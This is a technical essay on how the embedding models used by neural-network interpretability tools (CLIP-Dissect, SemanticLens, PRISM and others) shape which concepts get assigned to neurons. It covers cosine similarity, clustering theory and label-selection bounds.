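# How the auxiliary embedding model shapes which concepts interpretability tools find

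## How embedding models name and group what a network represents

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training determines what each unit responds to, so even the developers do not know this in advance. Interpretability researchers try to find out, often by collecting the inputs that activate a single unit most strongly and describing in a few words what they have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of this approach for language models, gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical descriptions.

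GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, far too many to describe by hand. Researchers therefore automate the work, and many of their tools use a second, ready-made model to measure how alike two inputs are or how well a word fits them. A description from such a tool may reflect the network under study, or the second model and the rules for using it.

The network under study is the *target network*, and a *feature* is any unit of it that someone wants to explain. The simplest kind of feature is a neuron. In a language model, a neuron is one intermediate value in a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each word's representation separately. In an image classifier, "neuron" usually refers to a whole channel, which is a map of responses across the image. A feature can also be a direction in activation space, or a unit of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a model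 trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a combination of neurons.

To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher runs a collection of inputs, the *probing dataset*, through the target network and keeps the *activating examples*, the inputs on which the feature responds most strongly. The researcher then has to name what these examples have in common. In 2017 Bau and colleagues automated this naming step for image networks with Network Dissection, which compared the area of a picture where a neuron fired with areas that people had outlined and named beforehand. Oikarinen and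 Weng (2022) point out in *CLIP-Dissect* that such outlines are expensive and that the method can find only concepts someone has outlined. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, dropped the fixed list of concepts. They showed people the activating regions of about 20,000 units, asked three people per unit what the regions had in common, and trained a captioning model, MILAN, on the answers.

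Both routes need human annotation of images. An *embedding model*, or *encoder*, offers a way around it. This is a separate pretrained model that turns a text or an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that closeness between vectors can stand for similarity. Developers commonly train encoders by contrast. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pairs of images and texts: training pulled the vector of each image toward the vector of its own text and pushed it away from the vectors of the other texts in the batch. The usual yardstick of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

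$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they point in opposite directions. The encoder's training does not involve any target network, so the similarities it assigns depend on its own training data. An interpretability tool that uses the encoder relies on those same similarities.

### CLIP-Dissect: matching a neuron to a list of words

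Oikarinen and Weng were among the first to use CLIP this way. Their method, CLIP-Dissect, needs a target network, a set of $N$ unlabeled probing images, and a *concept set*, the fixed list of $M$ candidate labels it can assign. Their default concept set was the 20,000 most common English words.

The procedure starts without the target network. CLIP turns each probing image $x_i$ into a vector $I_i$ and each candidate label $t_j$ into a vector $T_j$, and the inner products of these vectors fill an image-by-concept matrix:

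$$P_{i,j}=I_i\cdot T_j$$

Column $j$ of the matrix records how well word $j$ fits each of the $N$ images, according to CLIP.

Next the target network processes the same images. For neuron $k$, the program averages the response $A_k(x_i)$ over all positions in the picture (the averaging function is $g$) and collects the results in an activation vector:

$$q_k=[\,g(A_k(x_1)),\dots,g(A_k(x_N))\,]$$

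Every word now has a list of $N$ numbers from CLIP, and every neuron has a list of $N$ numbers from the target network. The neuron receives the word whose list matches its own best:

$$\text{label}(k)=t_l,\qquad l=\arg\max_m\ \mathrm{sim}(t_m,q_k;P)$$

Much depends on the choice of $\mathrm{sim}$. Cosine similarity between the two lists worked poorly, which Oikarinen and Weng put down to the weight it gives to images that barely activate the neuron. They settled on a measure called SoftWPMI, short for soft weighted pointwise mutual information. It begins by converting each row of $P$ into probabilities over the concept set with a softmax function, which makes the entries positive and makes them sum to one: $p(t_m\mid x_i)=\mathrm{softmax}(a\,P_{i,:})_m$, where $a$ is a constant that Oikarinen and Weng set to 10. The score of word $t_m$ for neuron $k$ is then

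$$\sum_i \log\bigl(1+w_{k,i}\,(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1)\bigr)\;-\;\lambda\log p(t_m)$$

Here $w_{k,i}$ is the assumed probability that image $i$ belongs among the neuron's examples. The sum is high when CLIP gives the word a high probability for all of those examples. The term after the minus sign penalises words that fit everything. In that term, $p(t_m)$ is the word's average probability over the example sets of all the neurons in the layer, and $\lambda$, which Oikarinen and Weng set to 1, controls the size of the penalty.

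The settings affect how much each of the two models contributes to a word's score. Oikarinen and Weng let $w_{k,i}$ decrease linearly from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to zero for all others. The strength of a neuron's response to an image therefore affects the score only through the image's rank, and rank usually makes little difference because 0.998 and 0.97 are nearly equal. It makes a real difference only where CLIP gives a word a probability close to zero, in which case the top image adds log 0.002, about -6.2, to the word's score and the hundredth adds log 0.03, about -3.5. So the target network contributes a ranked list of 100 images for each neuron in the layer, and the rest of the calculation depends on CLIP's numbers and the list of words. The word list also affects the scores because softmax divides each image's probability among all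 the candidates, so adding a near-synonym takes probability away from a word that was already there.

CLIP receives the whole picture, with no indication of which part activated the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng call this neglect of spatial information the main limitation of their method, CLIP-Dissect, compared with earlier work. It affects labels in the early layers of an image network, where neurons respond to simple patterns. One neuron in the first layer of ResNet-152, a standard image classifier, probably detects stripes, but CLIP-Dissect labeled it "zebra". Another probably detects something like blue but was labeled "underwater", a mistake that human annotators also made. CLIP-Dissect also missed the background when it labeled a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. The "zebra" label likely arose because pictures full of stripes are often pictures of zebras, and an encoder that learned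 from captions has strong associations with the animal. A missing word does not seem to be the cause, since CLIP-Dissect gave the label "stripes" to a neuron in a related network, ResNet-50.

Relying on CLIP can also help. Oikarinen and Weng probed ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs that contains no birds or dogs. CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct species for 22 of the 59 bird output neurons and the correct breed for 46 of the 118 dog output neurons. It identified the little blue heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, which a person would be unlikely to caption "heron". The label was correct because CLIP's scores for it rose and fell across the unrelated pictures in step with the neuron's responses. A label can therefore name something that isn't visible in the activating examples.

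Oikarinen and Weng acknowledged that the method works well only on concepts and images that CLIP handles well, and that it may fail on networks for specialised material such as astronomical images. They also wrote that a better encoder could replace CLIP with no other change to the algorithm. This allows an *encoder-swap experiment*, in which a researcher runs the same pipeline on the same target network twice and changes only the embedding model, so that any difference in the results comes from the encoder.

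### SemanticLens: placing neurons in the encoder's space

CLIP-Dissect compares a neuron with a word using their scores on many images, without placing the neuron in CLIP's vector space. SemanticLens, the tool that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) present in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, represents each neuron as a single vector in the encoder's space. Users can then search a network roughly as they would search a photo library.

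The tool first selects the images that activate a neuron most. It then crops them, because the relevant part may be small. For this it uses Concept Relevance Propagation, a technique that traces a neuron's response back to the pixels responsible, and it cuts away the parts of the image whose contribution falls below 1% of the highest value. (The technique did not yet exist for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, so Dreyer and colleagues used a rougher map of the neuron's responses there.) The encoder $\mathcal{F}$ turns each crop into a vector, and the average over the set of crops $\mathcal{E}_k$ stands for neuron $k$:

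$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{E}_k}\mathcal{F}(x)$$

In the experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, thirty crops were enough for a stable average. Most of the demonstrations used Mobile-CLIP, a compact relative of CLIP, as the encoder.

Cropping partly makes up for what CLIP-Dissect leaves out, since the encoder now receives mainly the pixels that affected the neuron's activation. Averaging the crops' vectors reduces the influence of stray background, as Dreyer and colleagues intend, but it causes a problem for polysemantic neurons. If half of a neuron's crops show dogs and half show cars, and the encoder gives the two groups perpendicular vectors of equal length, the average has a cosine similarity of only about 0.71 with each group. A label whose vector lies between the two groups could then score higher than either correct label. Dreyer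 and colleagues report that polysemantic neurons can have lower similarity to the available labels.

To label neurons, the user supplies a concept set, and the encoder turns each label into a vector $\vartheta_l$. The tool compares every label with the neuron and subtracts a baseline, the neuron's similarity to an empty text prompt $\vartheta_\varnothing$:

$$\text{label}(k)=\arg\max_l\ \bigl\{\cos(\vartheta_l,\vartheta_k)-\cos(\vartheta_\varnothing,\vartheta_k)\bigr\}$$

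The baseline, which is how well an empty prompt fits a neuron, is the same for every label tested on that neuron, so it cannot change which label ranks first. It does determine whether the neuron gets a label at all, because a label must fit better than the empty prompt to count. It also affects the results when a user searches for a concept such as "watermark" and the tool ranks all of a network's neurons by how well they fit it.

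Dreyer and colleagues used this method to examine ResNet50v2, an image classifier. They found over a hundred neurons related to dogs, as well as neurons that no label fitted better than the empty prompt. When they looked by eye at the unmatched neurons that mattered for recognising an ox, they found one that responded to Indian people, one to palm trees and one to watermarks, all of which happen to appear with oxen in the training photographs. The automatic results missed these concepts because the concept set had no suitable label for them, which is a *vocabulary gap*. For watermarks, at least, the encoder was evidently not at fault, since a text search for "watermark" with the same encoder retrieved neurons for watermarks and other superimposed text.

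Dreyer and colleagues also found no neuron that matched Angus or Hereford, two breeds of cattle. They concluded that the network had not learned these breeds and might need more training data. They may be right, but the search alone cannot confirm it. A network with neurons for both breeds would produce the same result if Mobile-CLIP gave an Angus, a Hereford and any other cow nearly the same vector. A distinction that the encoder loses in this way is an *encoder blind spot*, and later steps cannot recover it from the vectors.

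SemanticLens also measures how easy a neuron is to understand. Its clarity score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of the neuron's $n$ example vectors $\mathbf{v}_1,\dots,\mathbf{v}_n$:

$$I_{\text{clarity}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|}\right\|^2-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

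The right-hand form gives the same number without a table of all pairs. It scales every vector to length one, averages them, and measures the length of the average, which is shorter when the vectors point in different directions because they partly cancel out.

For polysemanticity the tool relies on *clustering*, which divides vectors into groups by closeness under rules that the analyst chooses. It splits a neuron's example vectors into $h$ groups, adds up the vectors $V^{(i)}$ within each group, and computes one minus the clarity of the sums:

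$$I_{\text{poly}}=1-I_{\text{clarity}}\left(\left\{\sum_{\mathbf{v}\in V^{(i)}}\mathbf{v}\ \Big|\ i=1,\dots,h\right\}\right)$$

Dreyer and colleagues used two groups throughout, which reduces the formula to one minus the cosine similarity of the two sums. A high value means that the two groups of examples point in different directions, so the neuron counts as polysemantic. They compared such scores with human judgements in a user study, but the scores measure angles in the encoder's space. In their example, the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish are similar in meaning, so two neurons for them would look redundant in that space, but a classifier that has to tell the two animals apart may use the neurons quite differently.

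### PRISM: sorting excerpts before describing them

For language models, PRISM uses an encoder to organise the evidence before anyone names it. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues designed the tool because most earlier ones gave each feature a single description, which is a poor fit for polysemantic features (*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, 2025).

PRISM cuts a large collection of web text into excerpts of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), shortening or padding texts as needed. It runs the excerpts through the target network and ranks them by the feature's mean activation over the whole excerpt. For each feature, it then takes 1,000 excerpts spaced evenly through the top 1% of the ranking. Kopf and colleagues prefer this to taking the 1,000 highest-ranked excerpts because it covers a wider range of strong responses.

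An encoder called gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct then turns each of the 1,000 excerpts into a vector, and *k-means* clustering sorts the vectors into five groups. K-means starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The analyst chooses the number of groups, so with $k=5$ every neuron gets five, however many things it does.

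Once the excerpts are grouped, a large language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main experiments) is asked to describe the pattern that the texts in each group share. It receives the 20 excerpts with the highest mean activation from each group, so it reads at most 100 of the 1,000. The other 900 or so influence the descriptions only by helping to determine where the groups lie. Square brackets mark the tokens where the feature's activation is above the 90th percentile for that excerpt, which is about 50 tokens in a full excerpt.

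The finished descriptions $s_1,\dots,s_5$ go back to the same encoder, $e$, for a polysemanticity score, which is the average cosine similarity over all ten pairs of descriptions:

$$\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\bigl(e(s_i),e(s_j)\bigr)$$

The scale runs the opposite way from SemanticLens: a low value means that the descriptions differ, and so that the feature is polysemantic. (One sentence in Kopf and colleagues' account of their settings has this the wrong way round, but their definition and their examples agree. A neuron in GPT-2 XL with clearly mixed descriptions scores 0.38, close to the 0.40 that human raters gave it.)

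The encoder receives plain excerpts of up to 512 tokens, with no indication of where in the text the feature activated. Kopf and colleagues describe the brackets as part of the labelling step, which comes after the clustering. The excerpts are therefore grouped by their overall similarity, regardless of what in them activated the feature. This fits poorly with the paper's definition of a concept as a cluster of "token-level inputs" that produce similar activations. The activations determine which excerpts enter the pool and later which tokens get brackets, but not how the excerpts are grouped.

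How much harm this does depends on the feature. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "a" in any context, and its 1,000 excerpts come from recipes, court reports and football coverage. The encoder will probably sort them by subject. Gemini then receives each group with "a" in brackets and can still identify that word every time. The five similar descriptions produce a high score, so the neuron correctly counts as having one meaning. A feature from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, seems similar. All five of its descriptions mention time and differ only in context.

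The reverse case is harder to fix. Suppose a neuron responds to both dates and place names, and the two often appear in the same kind of news story. The stories have similar vectors, so clustering doesn't separate the dates from the places. Gemini then receives groups in which both kinds of word are in brackets, and is prompted for "overarching concepts", according to the preprint of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. It might list both triggers, but it might instead write five vague descriptions of news reports, and the score would then wrongly indicate that the neuron has only one meaning.

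PRISM's showcase example, neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, is open to this kind of doubt. An earlier OpenAI list had marked the neuron as "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. Indefinite articles sound like something that could trigger a neuron, while personal experience sounds more like the subject of a passage. The neuron may well respond to both, but clustering whole passages would tend to produce descriptions of their subject even if the neuron did not respond to it.

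Because the same encoder clusters the excerpts and scores the descriptions, its errors at the two stages can also match. If gte-Qwen2 produces similar embeddings for two triggers, it tends to group their excerpts together, and if both triggers still reach the descriptions, it tends to rate those descriptions as similar. The score therefore cannot reveal a distinction that the encoder fails to capture.

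### Where else the encoder can enter

Other tools use the encoder at different stages, which changes what it can distort. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that breaks activating text into small units of meaning before embedding and clustering them. Its encoder compares short segments, while PRISM's compares passages, so the topic of the surrounding text has less influence on the grouping. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the segments form several well-separated clusters, but the separation is a property of the encoder's vectors, and one neuron is weak evidence for a general claim.

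*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool for browsing a map of 36,864 SAE features from the small language model SmolLM2. GPT5-mini first writes a short explanation of each feature from the 16 contexts that activate it most, with the activating token marked. An encoder, nomic-embed-text-v1.5, then embeds the explanations, and the tool uses the resulting vectors to group the features and draw the map. Because the encoder receives only the finished explanations and none of the original text, it can't change how a feature is described. It can still change which features appear as neighbours, and so which concepts a user browsing the map takes to be related.

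*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) groups a neuron's activating examples without a separate encoder. It builds a vector for each example from the target network's own internal state at the activating token, just before the layer that contains the neuron, so the similarity between examples depends on how the target network represents them. It then merges similar examples step by step until the remaining groups are further apart than a set distance, which lets the number of groups vary from neuron to neuron. The grouping still depends on the analyst's choice of that distance, which was 0.5 in the experiments.

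*PURE* (2024) combines the two approaches for image networks. It finds polysemantic neurons by taking the 100 images that activate a neuron most, cropping them, embedding the crops with CLIP and splitting them into two groups with k-means. It then divides such a neuron into two cleaner "virtual" ones by clustering the examples according to which lower-level units in the target network contributed to the neuron's response. The paper measures the improvement by distances between CLIP vectors, so the evaluation depends on an outside encoder even though the division is based on the neuron's internal causes.

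The number of groups is a separate choice from the encoder, and researchers have started to automate it. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) automatically set the number for each neuron in an image network, because they regard a preset number as a manual rule of thumb that limits how widely such methods apply.

### Three claims about the encoder's influence

Feldhus and Kopf end their survey by calling for research on the interpreting models themselves, so that "our window into one model is not distorted by the lens of another". They meant the language models that write descriptions. The concern also applies to embedding models, but "distorted" could mean several things for them, and evidence for one kind of distortion is often poor evidence for the others.

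The mildest claim is that the encoder changes the wording of labels. One encoder might label a neuron "dog" and another "puppy" or "canine", but a reader would expect much the same pictures to activate the neuron under any of these labels. With a concept set of 20,000 everyday words, near-ties between synonyms must be common, and small differences between encoders can change which synonym is chosen. Counting the labels that change after an encoder swap would therefore exaggerate the problem. It is better to check whether the old and new labels predict the same activations.

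A more serious claim is that the encoder changes which concepts a tool finds. The labels "zebra" and "stripes", for example, lead to different predictions about a photograph of a striped shirt. In PRISM, a different encoder could group the same 1,000 excerpts differently, so that the labelling model sees different examples and describes different concepts. It could also change which neurons count as polysemantic. Swapping the encoder while keeping everything else fixed tests this claim directly, but few experiments do this, and hardly any do it for text. Kopf and colleagues varied the number of clusters and replaced the language models that write the descriptions and the test texts, but they do not report changing the encoder, gte-Qwen2. Its effect on PRISM's results therefore has to be inferred from less direct evidence, such as tests of how encoders handle particular distinctions.

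The strongest claim is that an encoder makes some kinds of concept impossible to find. This requires that the encoder has blind spots and that they fall on distinctions target networks really use. A concept's absence from the results is not enough evidence, because a gap in the vocabulary would have the same effect. One check is to add the missing label and run the tool again. If the concept appears, the vocabulary was the problem. If it does not, the encoder may have a blind spot, or the target network may never have learned the concept, the same difficulty as with the Angus and Hereford cattle. Distinguishing these two explanations requires a network that is known to contain the concept.

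Whether a later step can recover a distinction that the embedding model misses also depends on the pipeline. CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens take the label directly from the encoder's vectors and don't return to the images. In PRISM, the labelling model reads the original excerpts with the activating tokens in brackets, so it can sometimes name a distinction that the vectors lost, as long as the 20 excerpts it reads include enough examples of each kind.

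## What theory says about similarity, clustering and fixed concept lists

Suppose that a feature in a language model fires on negated sentences. Half of its activating examples come from medical reports ("the drug did not lower blood pressure") and half from engineering reports ("the bridge does not meet the standard"). To keep the arithmetic small, suppose too that an encoder's vectors have only two coordinates, one for topic and one for negation. An encoder that gives topic the most weight might produce (1, 0.2) for the drug sentences and (-1, 0.2) for the bridge sentences. An encoder that gives negation the most weight might produce (0.2, 1) and (-0.2, 1). The cosine similarity between the two groups is then

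$$\frac{(1)(-1)+(0.2)(0.2)}{1.04}\approx-0.92\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{(0.2)(-0.2)+(1)(1)}{1.04}\approx+0.92$$

For two groups of examples, SemanticLens's polysemanticity measure is one minus this cosine. On a scale from 0 to 2, the feature scores 1.92 with the topic-heavy encoder and 0.08 with the other. An analyst would conclude that the same feature has two unrelated meanings with the first encoder and a single meaning with the second.

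Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) propose applying a statistical transformation that makes single axes easier to interpret, then reading each term as the similarity along one axis. In the example, negation contributes 0.04 to the total with the topic-heavy encoder and 0.96 with the other. The topic-heavy encoder would also give "the drug did lower blood pressure" a vector like (1, -0.2), which has a cosine of 0.92 with the vector for its denial. How far real encoders behave like this has to be measured.

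A good reply to this example is that in a pipeline such as PRISM, a language model reads the texts in each group and may notice the word "not" in both. This reply works better for the descriptions than for the score. The language model could still miss the negation, because it sees the drug sentences without the bridge sentences, and "drugs that failed in trials" fits every text in its group. The affirmative drug sentences that did not activate the feature would rule that description out, but the model does not receive them. Even if it writes "negated statements about drugs" for one group and "negated statements about bridges" for the other, PRISM's score still depends on the encoder, which may again place them far apart because of their topics. The reply does not apply to SemanticLens, which has no step where a language model reads the texts.

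### Which likenesses count

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that merely saying two things are similar has almost no content. One of his arguments assumes that two things are more alike the more properties they share, and that a property is simply the class of things that have it. In a world of $n$ things, a class that contains two given things may or may not contain each of the other $n-2$, so any two things share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties, and every pair is equally similar. For a useful measure, someone has to decide which properties matter, and Goodman held that this depends on the context and on who is comparing. A passer-by at an airport may compare suitcases by shape and colour, but the pilot cares mainly about their weight and the owners about their destination.

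An encoder's training determines which properties make two images similar in its embedding space. An encoder trained to match images with captions emphasizes properties that help with that task, but the target network may depend on properties that captions rarely mention.

Goodman also argued that resemblances between pairs cannot define a common quality, which bears directly on clustering. He imagined three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Every pair shares a colour, but no colour belongs to all three. If each disc gets a vector with one coordinate per colour, the vectors are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and every pair has a cosine of 0.5. Every pair also has a cosine of 0.5 when all three discs are half red and their other halves are blue, yellow and green, which gives the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1,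 0, 0, 1).

SemanticLens's clarity score averages similarity over pairs, so it is 0.5 for both sets, even though only the second has a property that all its members share. A clustering method that uses only pairwise similarities can't distinguish the sets either. The labelling step can, because the label "red" has a cosine of 0.87 with the average vector of the second set but only 0.58 with that of the first, where "blue" and "yellow" score the same. A middling clarity score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has one meaning, even when the encoder captures every relevant property perfectly.

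Goodman compared similarity to motion, which makes sense once someone fixes a frame of reference, so he did not think it was useless. An encoder supplies such a frame, which makes its scores well defined, but the frame may not suit the target network. He also noted that once we name the respect in which two things are similar, we can drop the word "similar" and just say that both have that property. Researchers can test the claim that a feature fires on negation, for example, with new negated and affirmative sentences about drugs and about bridges, and they need no encoder to do so. Goodman's argument doesn't show how often encoders mislead in practice, since he was writing about how philosophers use resemblance.

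### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

The two encoders in the negation example differ only in how they scale each coordinate. Dividing the first coordinate by five and multiplying the second by five turns (1, 0.2) into (0.2, 1). In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove that one way of training embeddings leaves this kind of scaling arbitrary.

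Their setting is a recommender system. A table $X$ records which users chose which items, and the model learns two matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that $XAB^\top$ comes close to $X$. The rows of $B$ serve as item vectors and the rows of $XA$ as user vectors, and the model predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. One common training objective is

$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^\top\|_F^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|_F^2$$

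where the second term discourages large numbers. Both terms depend on $A$ and $B$ only through the product $AB^\top$. For any invertible diagonal matrix $D$, which stretches or shrinks each coordinate separately,

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top=ADD^{-1}B^\top=AB^\top$$

So the stretched vectors make the same predictions and fit the data equally well, but the cosines between items change. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of $D$ makes the cosine between any two different items zero, a result that Steck and colleagues call "bizarre". They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items that fell into five known clusters, and trained 50-dimensional vectors. Three moderate choices of $D$ gave very different similarities between the items.

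A second objective, which penalises the size of the user vectors and the item vectors separately, removes this freedom. Its solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

The theorem does not prove that CLIP's similarities are arbitrary. It covers linear models only, and its strongest conclusion requires training on raw dot products with nothing to fix the scale of each coordinate. CLIP is trained with cosine similarity, which is one of the remedies that Steck and colleagues recommend. Dreyer and colleagues give CLIP's use of cosine similarity as a reason for using it in their interpretability tool, SemanticLens. Most current text encoders for search also use vectors of length one.

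A weaker version of the concern still applies to CLIP, because its training compares images with texts and never compares two images, whereas SemanticLens's clarity and polysemanticity scores compare images with images. The training therefore doesn't directly reward getting the angles between image embeddings right. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or larger problems, since developers combine several kinds of regularisation, each of which affects the scale of the coordinates in ways that are hard to trace.

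Some evidence from a deep model is consistent with this. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosines between word vectors from BERT, an older language model, with human judgements. The cosines understated the similarity of frequent words, even after the researchers controlled for words with several meanings. They traced the effect to how often words appeared in the training data. BERT's training does not involve cosines, so the finding applies more to tools that compare a language model's internal states than to encoders built for comparison.

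### What every clustering rule gives up

Clustering adds choices of its own, even when the similarities are beyond dispute. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can satisfy three simple requirements at once. The theorem concerns any function that takes the distances between points and returns a division into groups. The requirements are:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
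- *Richness*: for every possible division of the points, some set of distances produces it.
- *Consistency*: if distances within groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the groups do not change.

A short argument shows why richness, scale invariance and consistency conflict. Richness guarantees that some set of distances $d$ puts every point in its own group, and that another set $d'$ produces a different division. If we multiply $d'$ by a large enough number, every distance in it exceeds the matching distance in $d$. Scale invariance requires these enlarged distances to produce the same division as $d'$. But all distances in $d$ are between groups, and the enlarged distances are all greater than those in $d$, so consistency requires every point to stay in its own group, which contradicts the previous result.

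The theorem applies to any interpretability pipeline that groups vectors by distance alone, whatever the encoder. PRISM always returns five groups, so it lacks richness. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* stops merging at a set distance, so its method is not scale-invariant. A fixed distance also makes encoders harder to compare. Many language encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, a known problem that *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reviews, and a cut-off that separates several groups under one encoder might merge everything under a more crowded one. The theorem also applies to methods that set the number of groups automatically, as Lee, Kwon and colleagues do in *SPICE*. If a rule uses only distances and can return any grouping, it must violate scale invariance or consistency.

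K-means with a fixed number of groups also violates consistency, which can matter for polysemantic features. Suppose we want to divide 900 medical excerpts and 100 identical football excerpts into two groups. Any two medical excerpts are at distance 1 from each other, and each is at distance 1.5 from the football excerpts. K-means is meant to minimise the total squared distance from points to their group's centre, and the division that does so here separates medicine from football.

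A different encoder might distinguish cardiology from oncology by giving all 450 cardiology excerpts one vector and all 450 oncology excerpts another, while leaving every other distance unchanged. Under the consistency requirement, the groups should stay the same, because the only distances that changed are within the medical group, and they shrank. But the clustering objective, where lower is better, is now 225 if all the medical excerpts stay together and about 184 if the two specialties are separated and football is added to one of them. The best division therefore puts the football excerpts in a medical group, which makes the feature's second meaning harder to find even though the encoder draws finer distinctions.

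That example is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show how often such cases occur. The theorem is also less restrictive than its title suggests, because consistency is a demanding requirement that later theorists have modified. Single linkage, which merges the two groups with the closest pair of members, satisfies the modified set of requirements, and so does k-means when the data fall into sufficiently clear groups. The theorem is a good reason to distrust any claim that a number of clusters is simply a fact about a feature, but it gives little reason to distrust a grouping that several reasonable rules agree on.

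### Choosing the best label from a list

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the most direct theoretical treatment of labelling. They treat it as machine learning in reverse, because it involves searching for a human concept that matches a given network feature rather than training a network to match a given concept. Results about how well trained models generalise to new data can therefore be adapted to show how well a label generalises.

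In their framework, $f(x)$ is the feature's response to input $x$, and a concept is a function $c(x)$ that gives the probability that the concept is present. A tool has a finite concept set $C$ and a probing dataset $D$, and it chooses the concept with the highest measured similarity to the feature:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\in C}\ \widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c;D)$$

The hat on sim marks an estimate from the probing dataset. The quantity of interest is the true similarity, over all the inputs that the dataset is a random sample of. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate lies within $r$ of the true value for every concept on the list. Let $c^*$ be the concept with the highest true similarity. The chosen concept's estimate is at least as high as that of $c^*$, and each estimate can be wrong by at most $r$, so

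$$\mathrm{sim}(f,\hat c)\ \ge\ \mathrm{sim}(f,c^*)-2r$$

The size of $r$ depends on the similarity measure. The simplest is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the feature and the concept agree when both are reduced to on or off. For accuracy,

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2|D|}}$$

With 20,000 concepts, 50,000 inputs and 95% confidence, $r$ is about 0.0117 and $2r$ about 0.023. The bound depends on the length of the list only through a logarithm, so cutting the list to the 1,198 concepts of Broden, the annotated collection made for Network Dissection, would lower $2r$ only to about 0.021. This bound therefore gives a good reason to use a long concept set if the worry is a vocabulary gap, since the extra concepts raise $2r$ very little.

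When features fire rarely, an error of 0.023 in accuracy can correspond to a large difference in label quality. Yan and colleagues simulated two kinds of concept for a feature that fires on 5% of inputs. One concept was present in 60% of the inputs on which the feature fired, the other in less than 2%. Their accuracies were still about 0.96 and 0.95, because the feature and the concept were both off for most inputs. This difference is smaller than 0.023, so a tool could choose the much worse label and still satisfy the bound.

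Other measures separate the two concepts better but need more data. Precision is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present, so only inputs that make the feature fire count as data. If the feature fires on 5% of 50,000 inputs, $2r$ rises to about 0.10. AUROC, the chance that the feature responds more strongly to a random input with the concept than to one without it, is the measure most affected when a concept is rare. For a concept present in one input per thousand, its $2r$ would be about 0.74, which guarantees almost nothing. Yan and colleagues derived no formula for weighted pointwise mutual information, the family of scores that CLIP-Dissect uses, but in simulations its error shrank with more data at about the same rate as the other measures' errors.

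All of this concerns sampling error. The bound takes the functions $c(x)$ as given, whether they come from human annotators or from an encoder such as SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that a later method by Oikarinen and Weng uses. It cannot detect an encoder that assigns a concept to the wrong inputs. To see what difference this makes, let $c$ be the true concept and $\tilde c$ the encoder's version of it, both on or off, and let them disagree on a share $e$ of inputs. The feature can agree with one and disagree with the other only on those inputs, so

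$$\bigl|P(f=\tilde c)-P(f=c)\bigr|\ \le\ P(\tilde c\ne c)=e$$

The measured accuracy of a label can therefore be off by up to $e$, however large the dataset. If that limit holds for every concept on the list, the label that wins and the label that should have won can each be off by $e$, and the guarantee weakens to

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,\hat c)\ \ge\ \mathrm{sim}(f,c^*)-2r-2e$$

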